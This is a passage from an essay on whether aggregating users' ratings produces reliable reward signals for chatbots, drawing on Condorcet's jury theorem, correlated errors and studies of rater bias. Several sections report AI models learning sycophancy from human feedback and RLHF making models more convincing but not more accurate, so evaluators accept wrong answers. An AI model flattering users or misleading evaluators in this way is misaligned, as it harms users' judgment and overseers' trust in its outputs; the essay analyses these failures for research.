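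Suppose users rate the shop owner's two possible replies on a ten-point scale. The correction has a quality of 7 and the compliment a quality of 6, but flattery raises everyone's rating of the compliment by 1.5. The noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.

| Ratings of each reply | Noise in each average | Correction scores higher, without the bias | Correction scores higher, with the bias |
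|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 64% | 43% |
| 25 | 0.4 | 96% | 19% |
| 100 | 0.2 | over 99.9% | 4% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | nearly 100% | nearly 0% |

The top row shows that a single rater's competence is 0.64 without the bias and 0.43 with it. In the first case, more ratings make the crowd increasingly likely to be right. In the second, they make it reliably wrong. Averaging a million ratings shrinks the noise a thousandfold, which makes it possible to measure the effect of flattery to within a few thousandths of a point but doesn't reduce that effect.

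A shared bias changes the order of two responses only when it favors the worse one by more than the difference in quality. A bias that raised both equally would leave their order unchanged. If flattery added only 0.5 points, the correction would still score higher, and more ratings would help. A small bias is therefore most likely to reverse the order of responses that are nearly equal in quality, although less is at stake in each of those choices. But a company collects enough ratings to make the noise smaller than even a small bias. With these numbers, a bias of 0.1 points equals the noise at 400 ratings and is fifty times as large at a million.

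Reward models can tolerate a lot of random noise in their training labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some or all of the labels with random ones and tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a standard test where guessing scores about 0.5. The models scored 0.804 with a quarter of the labels random, 0.722 with three quarters random, and 0.532, close to chance, with all of them random. Shifting the ratings systematically made almost no difference, probably because this leaves most comparisons between responses intact.

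*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) seems to suggest the opposite. Its models learned to predict people's ratings from the scores of several AI judges. They still explained more than half of the variation in ratings when 30 percent of the training ratings were noisy, but less than 40 percent when half of the ratings were systematically distorted. Because the share of affected ratings differed, these figures don't show how much worse the distortion was than the noise. The models also had to predict the ratings themselves, so a uniform shift counted as an error even if it left the order of responses unchanged.

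A bias toward particular traits is closer to the problem of flattery. *ABC-Align* (2026) describes a synthetic test that separates this bias from noise. Each response has 20 numerical traits, and a fixed set of weights defines its true reward. Simulated human raters judge by the true weights with random noise, enough to make about 30 percent of the pairs ambiguous. A simulated AI rater uses weights tilted in one direction, with no added noise. As the simulated humans provide more labels, their random errors average out and a reward model moves toward the true weights. More labels from the AI rater move the model toward the tilted weights, even though that rater's consistency makes it look more reliable.

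A bias can survive averaging even if it affects only some raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider annotators whose stressful work might make them favor emotionally validating responses. If a fraction f of the votes comes from people in that state, and the state raises their probability of choosing the validating response by δ, the overall probability rises by f × δ. With f at 0.20 and δ at 0.15, an even split between two equally good responses becomes 53 percent to 47 percent in favor of the validating one. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured the effect in real preference data. But by Condorcet's mathematics, even a 53 percent tendency would give the validating response a majority of 1,001 independent votes about 97 percent of the time.

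Statistical checks for flukes don't catch a bias that raters share, either. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) presents a tool that sorts preference data by topic and lists the traits that raters favor or disfavor in each. It keeps only patterns that point the same way in two separate halves of the data. This removes many sampling flukes, but a shared bias will appear in both halves. Someone still has to read the list and decide whether, say, a preference for reassurance makes sense for that topic.

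A reward model may also exaggerate the biases of the people whose ratings it was trained on. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) altered single traits of responses and compared how closely people's and reward models' choices followed the change. It found that reward models can rely on such traits more heavily than people do. A reward model that reproduces the raters' bias exactly is therefore the best case.

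### What more ratings would achieve

If all five premises held, the optimistic argument would be very strong. Even if users were right about a trait only 50.1 percent of the time, the majority of a million independent votes would be right about 98 percent of the time. The company wouldn't need to identify its best raters or filter out careless ones. The error in the reward model's weights would shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many ratings would halve it, and products with more users would tend to become better behaved. Training could then favor accuracy, tact and caution in the proportions good responses require.

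A large collection of ratings can still contain too few from rare kinds of conversation. If one conversation in ten thousand is about drug doses, a collection of 100,000 hearts contains only about ten from such conversations. Training on other conversations may help, but the reward model will poorly estimate the weight of any trait that matters mainly in the rare ones. More data is the right remedy, as it is for careless taps and misread sentences.

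Collecting more ratings won't correct the bias toward the compliment to the shop owner, because every new rating includes the same 1.5 points of flattery. The company would do better to collect ratings without that bias, perhaps by asking owners again after they have met the loan officer. If the later ratings were unbiased and just as noisy, 100 for each reply would favor the correction more than 99.9 percent of the time, while even a million immediate ratings for each would almost never favor it.

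## Whether users favor the better response

Premise 2 is that raters favor the better response more often than not. A single figure for "users" can't test this, because the same people may judge some kinds of response well and others badly. Suppose they pick the better recipe 70 percent of the time and the better advice about a quarrel 40 percent of the time. If the two kinds of case are equally common, average competence is 0.55, which is above one half. With enough votes, though, a reward model that can distinguish recipes from quarrels will learn to favor the better recipes and the worse advice about quarrels.

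To measure how well users judge one kind of case, researchers need to determine which response was better without relying on the users' votes. They have done this most thoroughly for one trait, agreement with the user.

### Deserved and undeserved agreement

In 2023, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* reported evidence that people reward agreement. Whether a response matched the user's beliefs helped predict whether people chose it. When people compared correct and sycophantic answers about common misconceptions, they usually chose the correct one. But they chose a convincingly written sycophantic answer often enough to matter, and more often when the misconception was hard to recognize.

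These results supported a simple explanation of sycophancy, that human feedback teaches models to agree because people like agreement, though agreeing is a fault only when the user is wrong.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* takes this into account. Its researchers, at Meta, sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets:

- Chatbot Arena contains votes by visitors to Arena on responses to their own prompts.
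- HH-RLHF is Anthropic's public dataset. Annotators chose the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves.
- Community Alignment is Meta's dataset. Annotators in five countries chose among four responses.

A language model labeled each claim that users made as valid (the Earth orbits the Sun), partially valid, invalid (the Great Wall of China is visible from space), unsupported (turmeric cures arthritis) or contested (remote work is more productive). Two other labels were for claims based on faith or values and for personal claims that nobody else can verify, such as "My boss yelled at me today". The model also scored how agreeable each response was, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation.

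The researchers then compared the preferred response in each pair with the other response. The gap in the last column is the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred response less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% |
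| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% |

Excluding ties, raters preferred the more agreeable response about 59 percent of the time in HH-RLHF and Arena, and 52 percent in Community Alignment. Some of this preference is good judgment. When the user made a valid factual claim, the gap was more than 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Arena.

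The datasets diverge most on invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, such as a user's one-sided account of a quarrel. The gap was +23.4 percent among Arena's voters, +3.4 percent in HH-RLHF and −2.3 percent in Community Alignment, whose annotators were close to even. The less agreeable response to an invalid claim is usually the better one, so Arena's voters tended to favor the worse response. If none of these pairs were tied, they chose the less agreeable response only 38 percent of the time. If ties were as common as in the rest of the Arena data, they chose it in about 26 percent of the pairs that weren't tied.

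The study reports results for any group of more than 100 comparisons. In a group only slightly larger than that, a gap of −2.3 percent could easily be due to chance, but a gap of +23.4 percent would be hard to explain that way.

Arena's voters also favored agreement more when the stakes were higher. The gap was 7.8 percent when a mistake would do the user little harm and 16.3 percent when it could do serious harm. In HH-RLHF, the gap fell from 12.5 to 2.9 percent as the stakes rose.

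How the user asked also made a difference. When Arena's voters had made an invalid claim but shown they were open to criticism, they slightly preferred the less agreeable response, by 3.5 points. The shop owner who writes "please check my figures" may be a better judge of the reply than one who writes "make this sound impressive". But annotators in the other two datasets favored agreement even when the user seemed open to criticism, by 4.1 points in Community Alignment and 6.7 in HH-RLHF.

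The agreeableness score treats a gentle correction as more agreeable than a blunt one, although both correct the user. The researchers therefore also recorded whether each response actually failed, either by agreeing when it should have challenged the user or by strongly challenging a valid claim. If we take only the pairs in which one response failed and the other didn't, their figures give a direct estimate of competence:

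| Dataset | Raters avoided the undeserved agreement | Raters avoided the undeserved challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 45% | 74% |
| HH-RLHF | 42% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 50% | 61% |

Raters are much better at rejecting a response that wrongly disputes what a user says than one that wrongly agrees with it. This is probably because users who have the facts right can tell that the chatbot is mistaken, while users who have the facts wrong see it confirm what they already believe.

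These estimates depend on how well a language model recognizes failures. The model agreed with the majority of three human labelers on 92 percent of 299 test examples. But on Arena and HH-RLHF, the share of responses graded as undeserved agreement ranged from 31 to 42 percent across three language models. The preference for the more agreeable response appeared in every dataset with all three models. Random grading errors would also pull the estimates toward 50 percent, so true competence may be further from 50 percent than the estimates in both columns.

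The shortfall on undeserved agreement is small, but Shapira and colleagues show that training can amplify even a small preference.

### Voting for oneself and judging for others

The contrast between Arena and Community Alignment may come from their different rating tasks. Arena's visitors vote on answers to their own prompts. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that they learn which models wrote the answers only after voting. This prevents them from choosing a model because it is famous, but it doesn't make them impartial about matters that affect them personally.

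*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes a very different procedure for Community Alignment. Meta hired annotators at $28 to $90 an hour, trained them and tested their attention. The annotators explained 44 percent of their choices in writing, and people audited those explanations. Meta supplied the opening prompt for many conversations. For the first prompt, a model wrote three of the four responses to represent different values, because ordinary sampling tends to produce responses with similar outlooks.

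On Arena, the man who missed his partner's birthday dinner would be voting on his own conduct. In Community Alignment, an annotator might read about somebody else's missed dinner, compare several views of it, and have to explain the choice in writing. The annotator has less reason to want the man cleared. *From Preference Data to Personalization* similarly suggests that Arena's voters choose what they personally like, while Community Alignment's annotators may think more about values. HH-RLHF falls between the two both in how personal the choice was, since its annotators imagined that the request was theirs, and in its gap, which was +3.4 percent.

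But raters were not randomly assigned to these procedures, and the datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and raters' countries. Part of the contrast may reflect the choices on offer, since raters can show a preference for agreement only when the responses differ in how much they agree, and 70 percent of pairs in Community Alignment tied.

Careful procedures also don't give annotators knowledge they lack. Among Community Alignment's annotators in the United States, the gap on invalid factual claims was +10.1 percent, similar to the overall gap in HH-RLHF. On contested claims that users made about themselves, it was −14.2 percent. Training and distance from the dispute may help annotators resist flattery, but they still need to know how tax law treats a laptop to judge a claim about it.

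Agreeableness is also only part of quality. In Arena, both responses were equally agreeable in about half of the pairs, so something else decided those votes. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) sorted possible reasons for preferring a response into 21 categories and had people apply them to pairs from Arena. People chose "other reason(s)" only about 8 percent of the time, so the categories covered most of their reasons, but it took 21 of them. A voter who chooses an overly agreeable reply may be choosing it because it is clearer or more complete, so the vote can favor the better response overall even though it rewards a fault.

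### Advice about conflicts

An experiment can remove this ambiguity by varying only whether the response takes the user's side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

In the first two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from r/AmITheAsshole. The forum had blamed the writer in all four, but participants didn't know that. Each participant read one reply, which either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions.

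Participants in all three experiments gave the sycophantic advice higher marks for quality, by 9 to 15 percent. They were also more willing to ask the same source again, by 13 percent in the live chats. Yet it made them worse at seeing their own part in the conflict:

| Change with sycophantic advice | Two imagined-conflict experiments | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | up 62% and 43% | up 25% |
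| Willingness to repair the relationship | down 28% and 21% | down 10% |

In open-ended letters to the other person, 75 percent of participants who had received the disapproving advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received the sycophantic advice.

No participant compared the two kinds of advice side by side, so the experiments don't measure competence directly, but the live chats allow a rough estimate. On a seven-point scale, people rated the sycophantic chatbot's quality 0.46 points higher than the other chatbot's, and the published margin of error implies a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the sycophantic chatbot would be higher than one of the other chatbot about 59 percent of the time. If the disapproving advice was better, that would put competence near 0.41.

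The assumption is reasonable for the imagined conflicts, where the forum had blamed the writer. It is weaker for the real ones, because nobody established who had been at fault, and some participants may have deserved support. The experiments also compared only endorsement and disapproval, with no neutral version. Cheng and colleagues found that readers often took neutral replies as endorsement. A tactful reply that acknowledged the man's workload and then asked how his partner had felt might have earned better ratings than outright disapproval.

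Other findings make it less likely that better presentation would solve the problem. In one of the imagined-conflict experiments, the researchers varied the tone as well as the content. A warm, humanlike style didn't significantly change how people rated the quality of the advice, or how much sycophancy affected their judgment. In the other, they told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People rated the same text higher when they thought a person had written it, but the sycophantic version swayed them just as much either way.

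Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". They mistook agreement for impartiality, so asking them to rate honesty instead of satisfaction might not change the result.

### Ratings before and after regret

These participants knew they were in a study. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined thumbs that people had given to Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, in ordinary use. They sampled more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 and had a language model look for three risks:

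- The chatbot might distort the user's beliefs, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory.
- The user might hand over moral judgments, for example by asking whether a partner is a bad person and accepting the verdict.
- The user might hand over personal decisions, for example by sending a partner messages that the chatbot had written.

For all three risks, conversations with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. The pattern was consistent across subjects, so it wasn't just that people rate chats about relationships more generously than chats about software.

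A risky conversation, such as one where a user asks for help with a difficult message, may still turn out well, so the researchers also looked for signs in the conversation that harm had occurred. In some conversations, users had adopted a false belief and acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. Most of these users still held the belief when the conversation ended. Their conversations had an above-average share of thumbs up.

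In other conversations, users had sent a message the chatbot wrote, then came back to complain about it with comments like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". The share of thumbs up in these conversations was well below average.

Both groups had been badly served, but only the second knew it. We would expect the contrast between them if people rate a response by what they know about its consequences. But some of the contrast comes from the method, because the language model often identified the second group by their expressions of regret, and people who express regret are unlikely to press thumbs up. That group also leaves out people who regretted a message but never returned to say so.

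The ratings also apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Users who leave ratings may differ from those who don't. So although the results show that thumbs ratings miss many harmful conversations, they don't establish how often a user would choose a harmful reply over a better one.

Such conversations are rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, severe distortion of beliefs was possible in 0.076 percent, and there were signs that it had happened in 0.048 percent. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of one of the three kinds, compared with under 1 percent of those about software development, which made up roughly 40 percent of use. A company could therefore have excellent ratings overall, and deserve most of them, even if its ratings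 for conversations about relationships were misleading.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses. They generated 32 responses to each of 360 prompts written to invite the three risks, then checked which ones the reward model scored highest. Choosing by its scores didn't change the share of risky responses much. The reward model therefore didn't show the clear preference for risky responses that the raw thumbs ratings suggest, but it didn't reliably protect against them either.

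### Length, formatting and vocabulary

Evidence from sites modeled on Arena shows that people can also prefer a response for how it looks, and that this effect is easy to overstate.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, had ten AI agents each train a chatbot from the same starting model. Visitors to an AI conference and people online then compared the chatbots' answers without knowing which was which. The longer answer won 72 percent of the votes that weren't ties. That sounds like a strong bias, but better chatbots may simply write longer answers. The team therefore estimated the effect of length while allowing for which chatbots were competing and how they formatted their answers:

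P(A preferred to B) = σ(difference in the chatbots' ratings + γ × difference in style)

This is the Bradley-Terry model with an extra term for style, and γ measures how much a difference in style moves the vote. For length, γ was 0.17 in the first round, which means an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 54 percent of the time if the chatbots were otherwise equal. The margin of error for γ included zero. In a second round, after the agents had retrained their chatbots, γ was 0.39, which corresponds to a win rate of about 60 percent, and the effect was clear.

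Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed far more votes, 137,293 from a French government site that compares 116 models. They measured formatting, length, readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary. After controlling for the other features, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11 percent higher odds of winning, which raises a 50 percent chance to 52.6 percent. More varied vocabulary had a larger effect, equivalent to raising that chance to 53.9 percent. Whether an answer appeared on the left or right made no difference.

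These preferences are modest, but they can change which model ranks higher. Adjusting the rankings for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. Models that used a lot of formatting tended to fall.

The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily the right one. Bold text can help readers find what they need, and a longer answer may be more complete. One chatbot in the first round of *RSI Arena* had a median answer of only 61 tokens, about 45 words, and its users may well have wanted more. Zilinskas and colleagues compared both rankings with independent tests of ability and found no evidence that the adjusted one measured ability better. They recommend publishing the two side by side.

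Surface features also explain little of how people vote. A calculation that used only the models' identities and the formatting of their answers classified 63.5 percent of the French votes correctly. Adding length, readability, sentence structure and vocabulary raised this to 64.2 percent. A liking for bold text makes users less likely to pick the better answer only when it outweighs a real difference in quality. These studies can't show how often that happens because they have no independent judgment of which answer in each pair was better.

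### Mistakes that users can see

People almost always catch obvious mistakes. Huang and colleagues mixed in pairs in which one answer was off topic, and voters passed 261 of these 269 checks over the two rounds. Few real choices are this easy, so that result is closer to an upper limit on how often users favor the better response than to a typical rate.

Users also do well on more ordinary comparisons. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the site, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues had experts compare pairs of answers on which visitors had already voted. The experts didn't know which models had written the answers, and they checked facts with a search engine. They agreed with the visitors 72 to 83 percent of the time, nearly as often as two experts agreed with each other (about 79 to 90 percent). The pairs matched GPT-4 Turbo with clearly weaker models, so the choice was easier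 than it would be between two of today's leading models.

Votes can also rank whole models sensibly. Across the chatbots in *RSI Arena*, people's ratings correlated at 0.73 with progress on tests of ability. The correlation was 0.95 for WildBench, a test of everyday requests, but a language model grades that test, and its grades may reflect the same taste in style as people's votes. Votes didn't track competition mathematics, and the chatbot with the best score on one contest came eighth of ten in the voting, probably because few visitors asked questions that hard. With only ten chatbots, these correlations are rough, and they describe average quality, which can hide a weakness on one kind of question.

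People judge best when they can see the result, as Liang and colleagues' shoppers could once they learned whether the product met their needs. Cursor's users are in a similar position when they run code its model has edited, because they are unlikely to mistake a program that crashes for a good one, however politely the chatbot presents it.

But running a program doesn't reveal every error. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long text or solved a programming problem. RLHF made the models more convincing but not more accurate. People's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. Some of the faulty programs passed every test the evaluators tried.

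The models in that study are old, and developers now have a partial remedy for code. Shapira and colleagues point out that a reward can come from automated tests or a proof checker instead of human judgment. The tests must still cover whatever could go wrong. A freelancer who asks for a program to track her deductions can see that it runs, but she may not notice that it wrongly deducts the full price of her laptop.

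This difference between visible and hidden errors suggests that a thumbs-down is often better evidence than a thumbs-up. Someone who presses thumbs down has usually noticed something, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that users' written objections helped models fix problems they would otherwise have missed. Someone who presses thumbs up may have checked the answer or overlooked a mistake. A thumbs-down can still be wrong, as when the tenant objects to the chatbot's refusal to make a fake payslip, or when a user dislikes a correct answer.

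The table groups the evidence by type of case. The percentages are estimates of competence unless otherwise noted. The studies defined the better response in different ways, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Kind of case | Side of one half | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One answer is off topic | Far above (97%) | Huang and colleagues |
| Ordinary questions, with one model clearly stronger | Above (72–83% agreement with experts) | Chiang and colleagues |
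| The rater has learned how a purchase turned out | Above | Liang and colleagues |
| The user has sent a message the chatbot wrote and regrets it | Probably above, since thumbs up are rarer than average | Sharma and colleagues |
| One response wrongly disputes a valid claim | Above (59–74%) | *From Preference Data to Personalization* |
| The user believes a common misconception | Above, but closer to one half when it is hard to recognize | *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* |
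| The answers differ mainly in length or formatting | Unclear | Zilinskas and colleagues |
| A program or reading answer has hidden errors | Unclear, and lower after RLHF | Wen and colleagues |
| One response wrongly agrees with the user | Slightly below among Arena's voters (45%) and HH-RLHF's annotators (42%), even in Community Alignment | *From Preference Data to Personalization* |
| The user makes an invalid moral or interpersonal claim | Below among Arena's voters (at most 38%), about even in Community Alignment | *From Preference Data to Personalization* |
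| The user asks for advice about a conflict and is at fault | Below (roughly 41%) | Cheng and colleagues |
| The user has adopted a false belief that the chatbot confirmed | Probably below, since thumbs up are more common than average | Sharma and colleagues |

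## Whether users' errors are independent

The percentages in that table describe individual raters. The accuracy gained by combining a million raters depends on premise 3, that their errors don't share causes. If the same confident sentence in a tax reply misleads a hundred freelancers, their votes add little information beyond the first one.

### When people see each other's votes

The most obvious way for errors to spread is from one voter to the next. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors chose without knowing what anyone else had downloaded. The rest were split into eight groups and saw how often earlier members of their group had downloaded each song.

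All eight groups started from zero downloads but ended with different charts, so downloads didn't simply reflect the songs' appeal. One song that ranked 26th among people choosing alone came first in one group and 40th in another. The independent listeners' favorites rarely did badly, and the songs they liked least rarely did well, but the songs in between could rank almost anywhere.

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, measured how a single early vote affects later votes. On a news site where readers vote comments up or down, they gave a fake first vote to some of about 100,000 new comments, chosen at random. A fake up-vote made the next reader 32 percent more likely to vote the comment up and raised its final score by 25 percent on average. Readers tended to correct a fake down-vote, so it had no lasting effect. Herding on this site therefore pushed scores only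 upward, and more readers didn't remove the error.

When a user gives a chatbot's reply a thumbs-up, other users don't see the conversation or the rating, so it can't influence their votes. But users can still make the same mistake without influencing each other.

### Common causes

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) imagine a government that, in late 2007, asks its economic advisers whether a recession is coming and prevents them from talking to each other. The advisers may still all be wrong, because they have read the same bank balance sheets, which make the banks look healthier than they are, and interpret them with the same theory. Weather that gives them all a headache could also make them err together.

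A common cause is a factor that influences many votes at once. It makes one person's error evidence about the next person's. If two advisers rely on the same balance sheets and the first is wrong, the sheets were probably misleading, so the second is probably wrong too. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed in 1956 that any correlation between things that don't affect each other comes from common causes and disappears once we hold those causes fixed.

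Common causes can be unrelated to the question the voters are answering. In *Independent Opinions?* (2013), Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of sunny weather that puts every juror in a forgiving mood. A juror's bad night's sleep is a private cause. It affects only one vote, so its effect averages out in a large jury.

Chatbot users' errors have many common causes. People who grew up in the same culture tend to share misconceptions and ideas about what a polite answer sounds like. Users also rate answers through the same interface, which shows them the thumbs-up button at the same point, usually before they know how the advice turned out.

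The most important common cause of users' errors is probably the reply itself. When the freelancer asks whether she can deduct her whole laptop, she rates the reply mainly on the evidence it gives her. Thousands of other freelancers who ask the same question may get much the same explanation in the same assured tone. If a wrong reply convinces her, it will probably convince them too, so their errors won't be independent.

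### Jurors who share the same evidence

Condorcet's theorem treats each vote as a separate signal about the truth, as if each juror had found a different clue at the crime scene. Dietrich and List (2004) point out in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that real jurors all respond to the evidence presented in court, which doesn't grow with the size of the jury. If that evidence is misleading, for example because the wind blew an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, adding jurors doesn't make it less misleading.

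In their model, whether the defendant is guilty affects what evidence turns up, and the jurors respond only to that evidence. Every body of evidence has an ideal interpretation, meaning the verdict that a perfectly competent observer would reach without knowing the truth. Given the evidence, the jurors reach their verdicts independently, and each has a better than even chance of matching the ideal interpretation.

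Let q be the probability that the ideal interpretation is true, and suppose it's the same for guilty and innocent defendants. Let M be the probability that a majority of jurors reaches that interpretation. Then:

P(the majority is correct) = qM + (1 − q)(1 − M)

The second term covers cases where the evidence is misleading and the majority misreads it, reaching the truth by luck. As the jury grows, M approaches 1, and the probability of a correct verdict approaches q. Suppose q is 0.9 and each juror has a 0.6 probability of interpreting the evidence correctly. One juror is right 58 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 jurors is right about 88 percent of the time. No jury of any size can do better than 90 percent, because adding jurors corrects for individual misreadings but not for misleading evidence.

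Earlier models of dependent voting had usually concluded that dependence makes a jury approach certainty more slowly. In this model the jury never reaches certainty, even when it is unanimous. If half of all defendants are guilty and q is 0.9, a unanimous guilty verdict from ten million jurors still leaves a 10 percent chance that the defendant is innocent, so a court that required 95 percent certainty could never convict anyone.

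Users are sometimes better placed than these jurors. People who cook from a chatbot's recipe each test it in their own kitchen, and programmers run its code on their own projects, so each new rating adds some new evidence as well as another reader's judgment. This is a further reason to collect ratings after people have tried the advice, because before then everyone has only the same text to judge.

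### How many votes a crowd is worth

Correlation measures how strongly raters' errors go together. It is 0 if one rater's error tells us nothing about another's, and 1 if they always err on the same cases. If n votes have an average correlation of r, averaging them reduces noise as much as averaging this number of independent votes would:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from Leslie Kish, a statistician who worked on surveys. Even a weak correlation greatly reduces the value of a large crowd:

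| Average correlation | 10 votes | 100 votes | 1,000,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 91 | 999 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If users' errors have a correlation of r with each other, averaging their votes reduces noise no more than averaging 1/r independent votes would, however many people vote. At a correlation of 0.1, a million votes are no better than ten independent ones.

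However, the formula describes how much the vote share varies from case to case, not how likely the majority is to be right. Suppose raters are right 60 percent of the time overall and their errors have a correlation of about 0.1, so that a crowd of any size is worth at most about ten effective votes. The raters might be right 51 percent of the time on three quarters of cases and 87 percent on the rest. A large enough crowd would then be right on every case, because its members are more likely to be right than wrong on both kinds of case. But if they were right 75.5 percent of the time on half of the cases and 44.5 percent on the other half, a very large crowd would be right only half the time.

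### Following an opinion leader

Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989), in *Modelling Dependence in Simple and Indirect Majority Systems*, studied a simple source of correlation. Each voter copies an opinion leader with probability π (a label here, not the number 3.14) and otherwise votes on their own judgment. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, translates this probability into the standard measure of correlation. If the leader and the voters are equally competent:

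r = π²

The correlation is π² because two votes are linked only when both voters copy the leader, which happens with probability π × π. A correlation of 0.1 therefore means each voter copies the leader about 32 percent of the time.

When the leader is wrong, a voter can be right only by ignoring the leader and then judging correctly, which has probability (1 − π)p. A large crowd can overrule a mistaken leader only if that probability is above one half. With p at 0.6, voters must copy the leader less than one time in six, so the correlation must be below about 0.028. Above that threshold, an unlimited crowd is right exactly when the leader is, which is 60 percent of the time.

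For a chatbot user, the leader can be the chatbot itself. A user who accepts an answer they can't check relies on the chatbot both for the answer and for the judgment that it is correct.

Karge also covers leaders who are more or less competent than the voters, and the result shows a weakness in using correlation as a warning sign. A leader who is always wrong creates no correlation, because correlation requires the leader's influence to vary. Suppose voters who would be right 60 percent of the time on their own copy such a leader one time in five. Each is now right 48 percent of the time, and their votes are still independent. If replies on some subject always push users toward the flattering answer, a large majority of users could reliably choose the wrong reply without any test detecting correlated errors.

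### Independence or competence, but not both

Holding common causes fixed makes users' errors independent again, so it may seem that Condorcet's theorem could be applied to one set of circumstances at a time. For example, if a group of freelancers have all read the same misleading reply, their remaining differences are individual, such as how carefully each of them read it or what an accountant once told them.

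Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, shows why this doesn't rescue the theorem. The theorem requires that people are usually right and that their errors are independent, and both must hold for the same cases. It is plausible that people are usually right across a broad range of cases, where misleading ones are the exception. But circumstances vary across that range, which makes people's errors correlated. Independence becomes plausible once we consider a single case and fix everything the raters share, including the evidence, but that case is sometimes misleading, and then most of them will be wrong.

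A user's specific competence is the probability that they judge correctly given fixed circumstances. When those circumstances are misleading, this probability is below one half, so if users judge independently, the majority of a large crowd is almost certain to be wrong.

A company can't easily recognize these cases. As Dietrich points out, telling whether a case is misleading requires knowing the right answer, and a company that already knew the answer wouldn't need the votes. But it can pay experts to check a sample.

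### What an unlimited crowd can achieve

Dietrich and Spiekermann's Competence-Sensitive Jury Theorem accepts that some cases are misleading. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it has two premises:

- Votes are independent given the circumstances that voters share.
- Specific competence is the same for every voter and tends to exceed one half. That is, it's at least as likely to be any given amount above one half as to be the same amount below it. For example, it must be 0.6 at least as often as it is 0.4.

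Under these premises, larger crowds are still more reliable than smaller ones. But as the crowd grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches:

P(specific competence is above 1/2) + ½ × P(specific competence is exactly 1/2)

The crowd ends up wrong on every misleading case, no better than chance on neutral cases, and right on all the others.

Suppose each user has a 60 percent chance of being right on 80 percent of cases and a 40 percent chance on the other 20 percent. One user is then right 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56 percent of the time. As more users are added, the majority's accuracy approaches a limit of 80 percent. The correlation between users' errors in this example is only about 0.026, which would be easy to overlook.

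The second premise matters too. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2011), in *Epistemic Democracy with defensible premises*, describe economists who are right 99 percent of the time on easy problems and 49 percent on difficult ones, with both kinds equally common. One economist is right 74 percent of the time, which sounds very competent. But their specific competence is sometimes 0.49 and never 0.51, so the premise fails, and adding economists makes the majority less reliable:

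| Number of voters | Users: 0.6 on 80% of cases, 0.4 on 20% | Economists: 0.99 on half of cases, 0.49 on half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 74% |
| 11 | 65% | 74% |
| 101 | 79% | 71% |
| 1,001 | 80% | 63% |
| 10,001 | 80% | 51% |
| Unlimited | 80% | 50% |

Real chatbot users may resemble the economists. They nearly always reject off-topic answers, but Arena's voters avoid undeserved agreement slightly less than half the time. A small group often gets cases of undeserved agreement right by luck, but a very large group almost never does. However, nobody has measured how common each level of specific competence is among users. Arena's figure is also an average over many different conversations, and in some of them users probably avoid undeserved agreement well over half the time.

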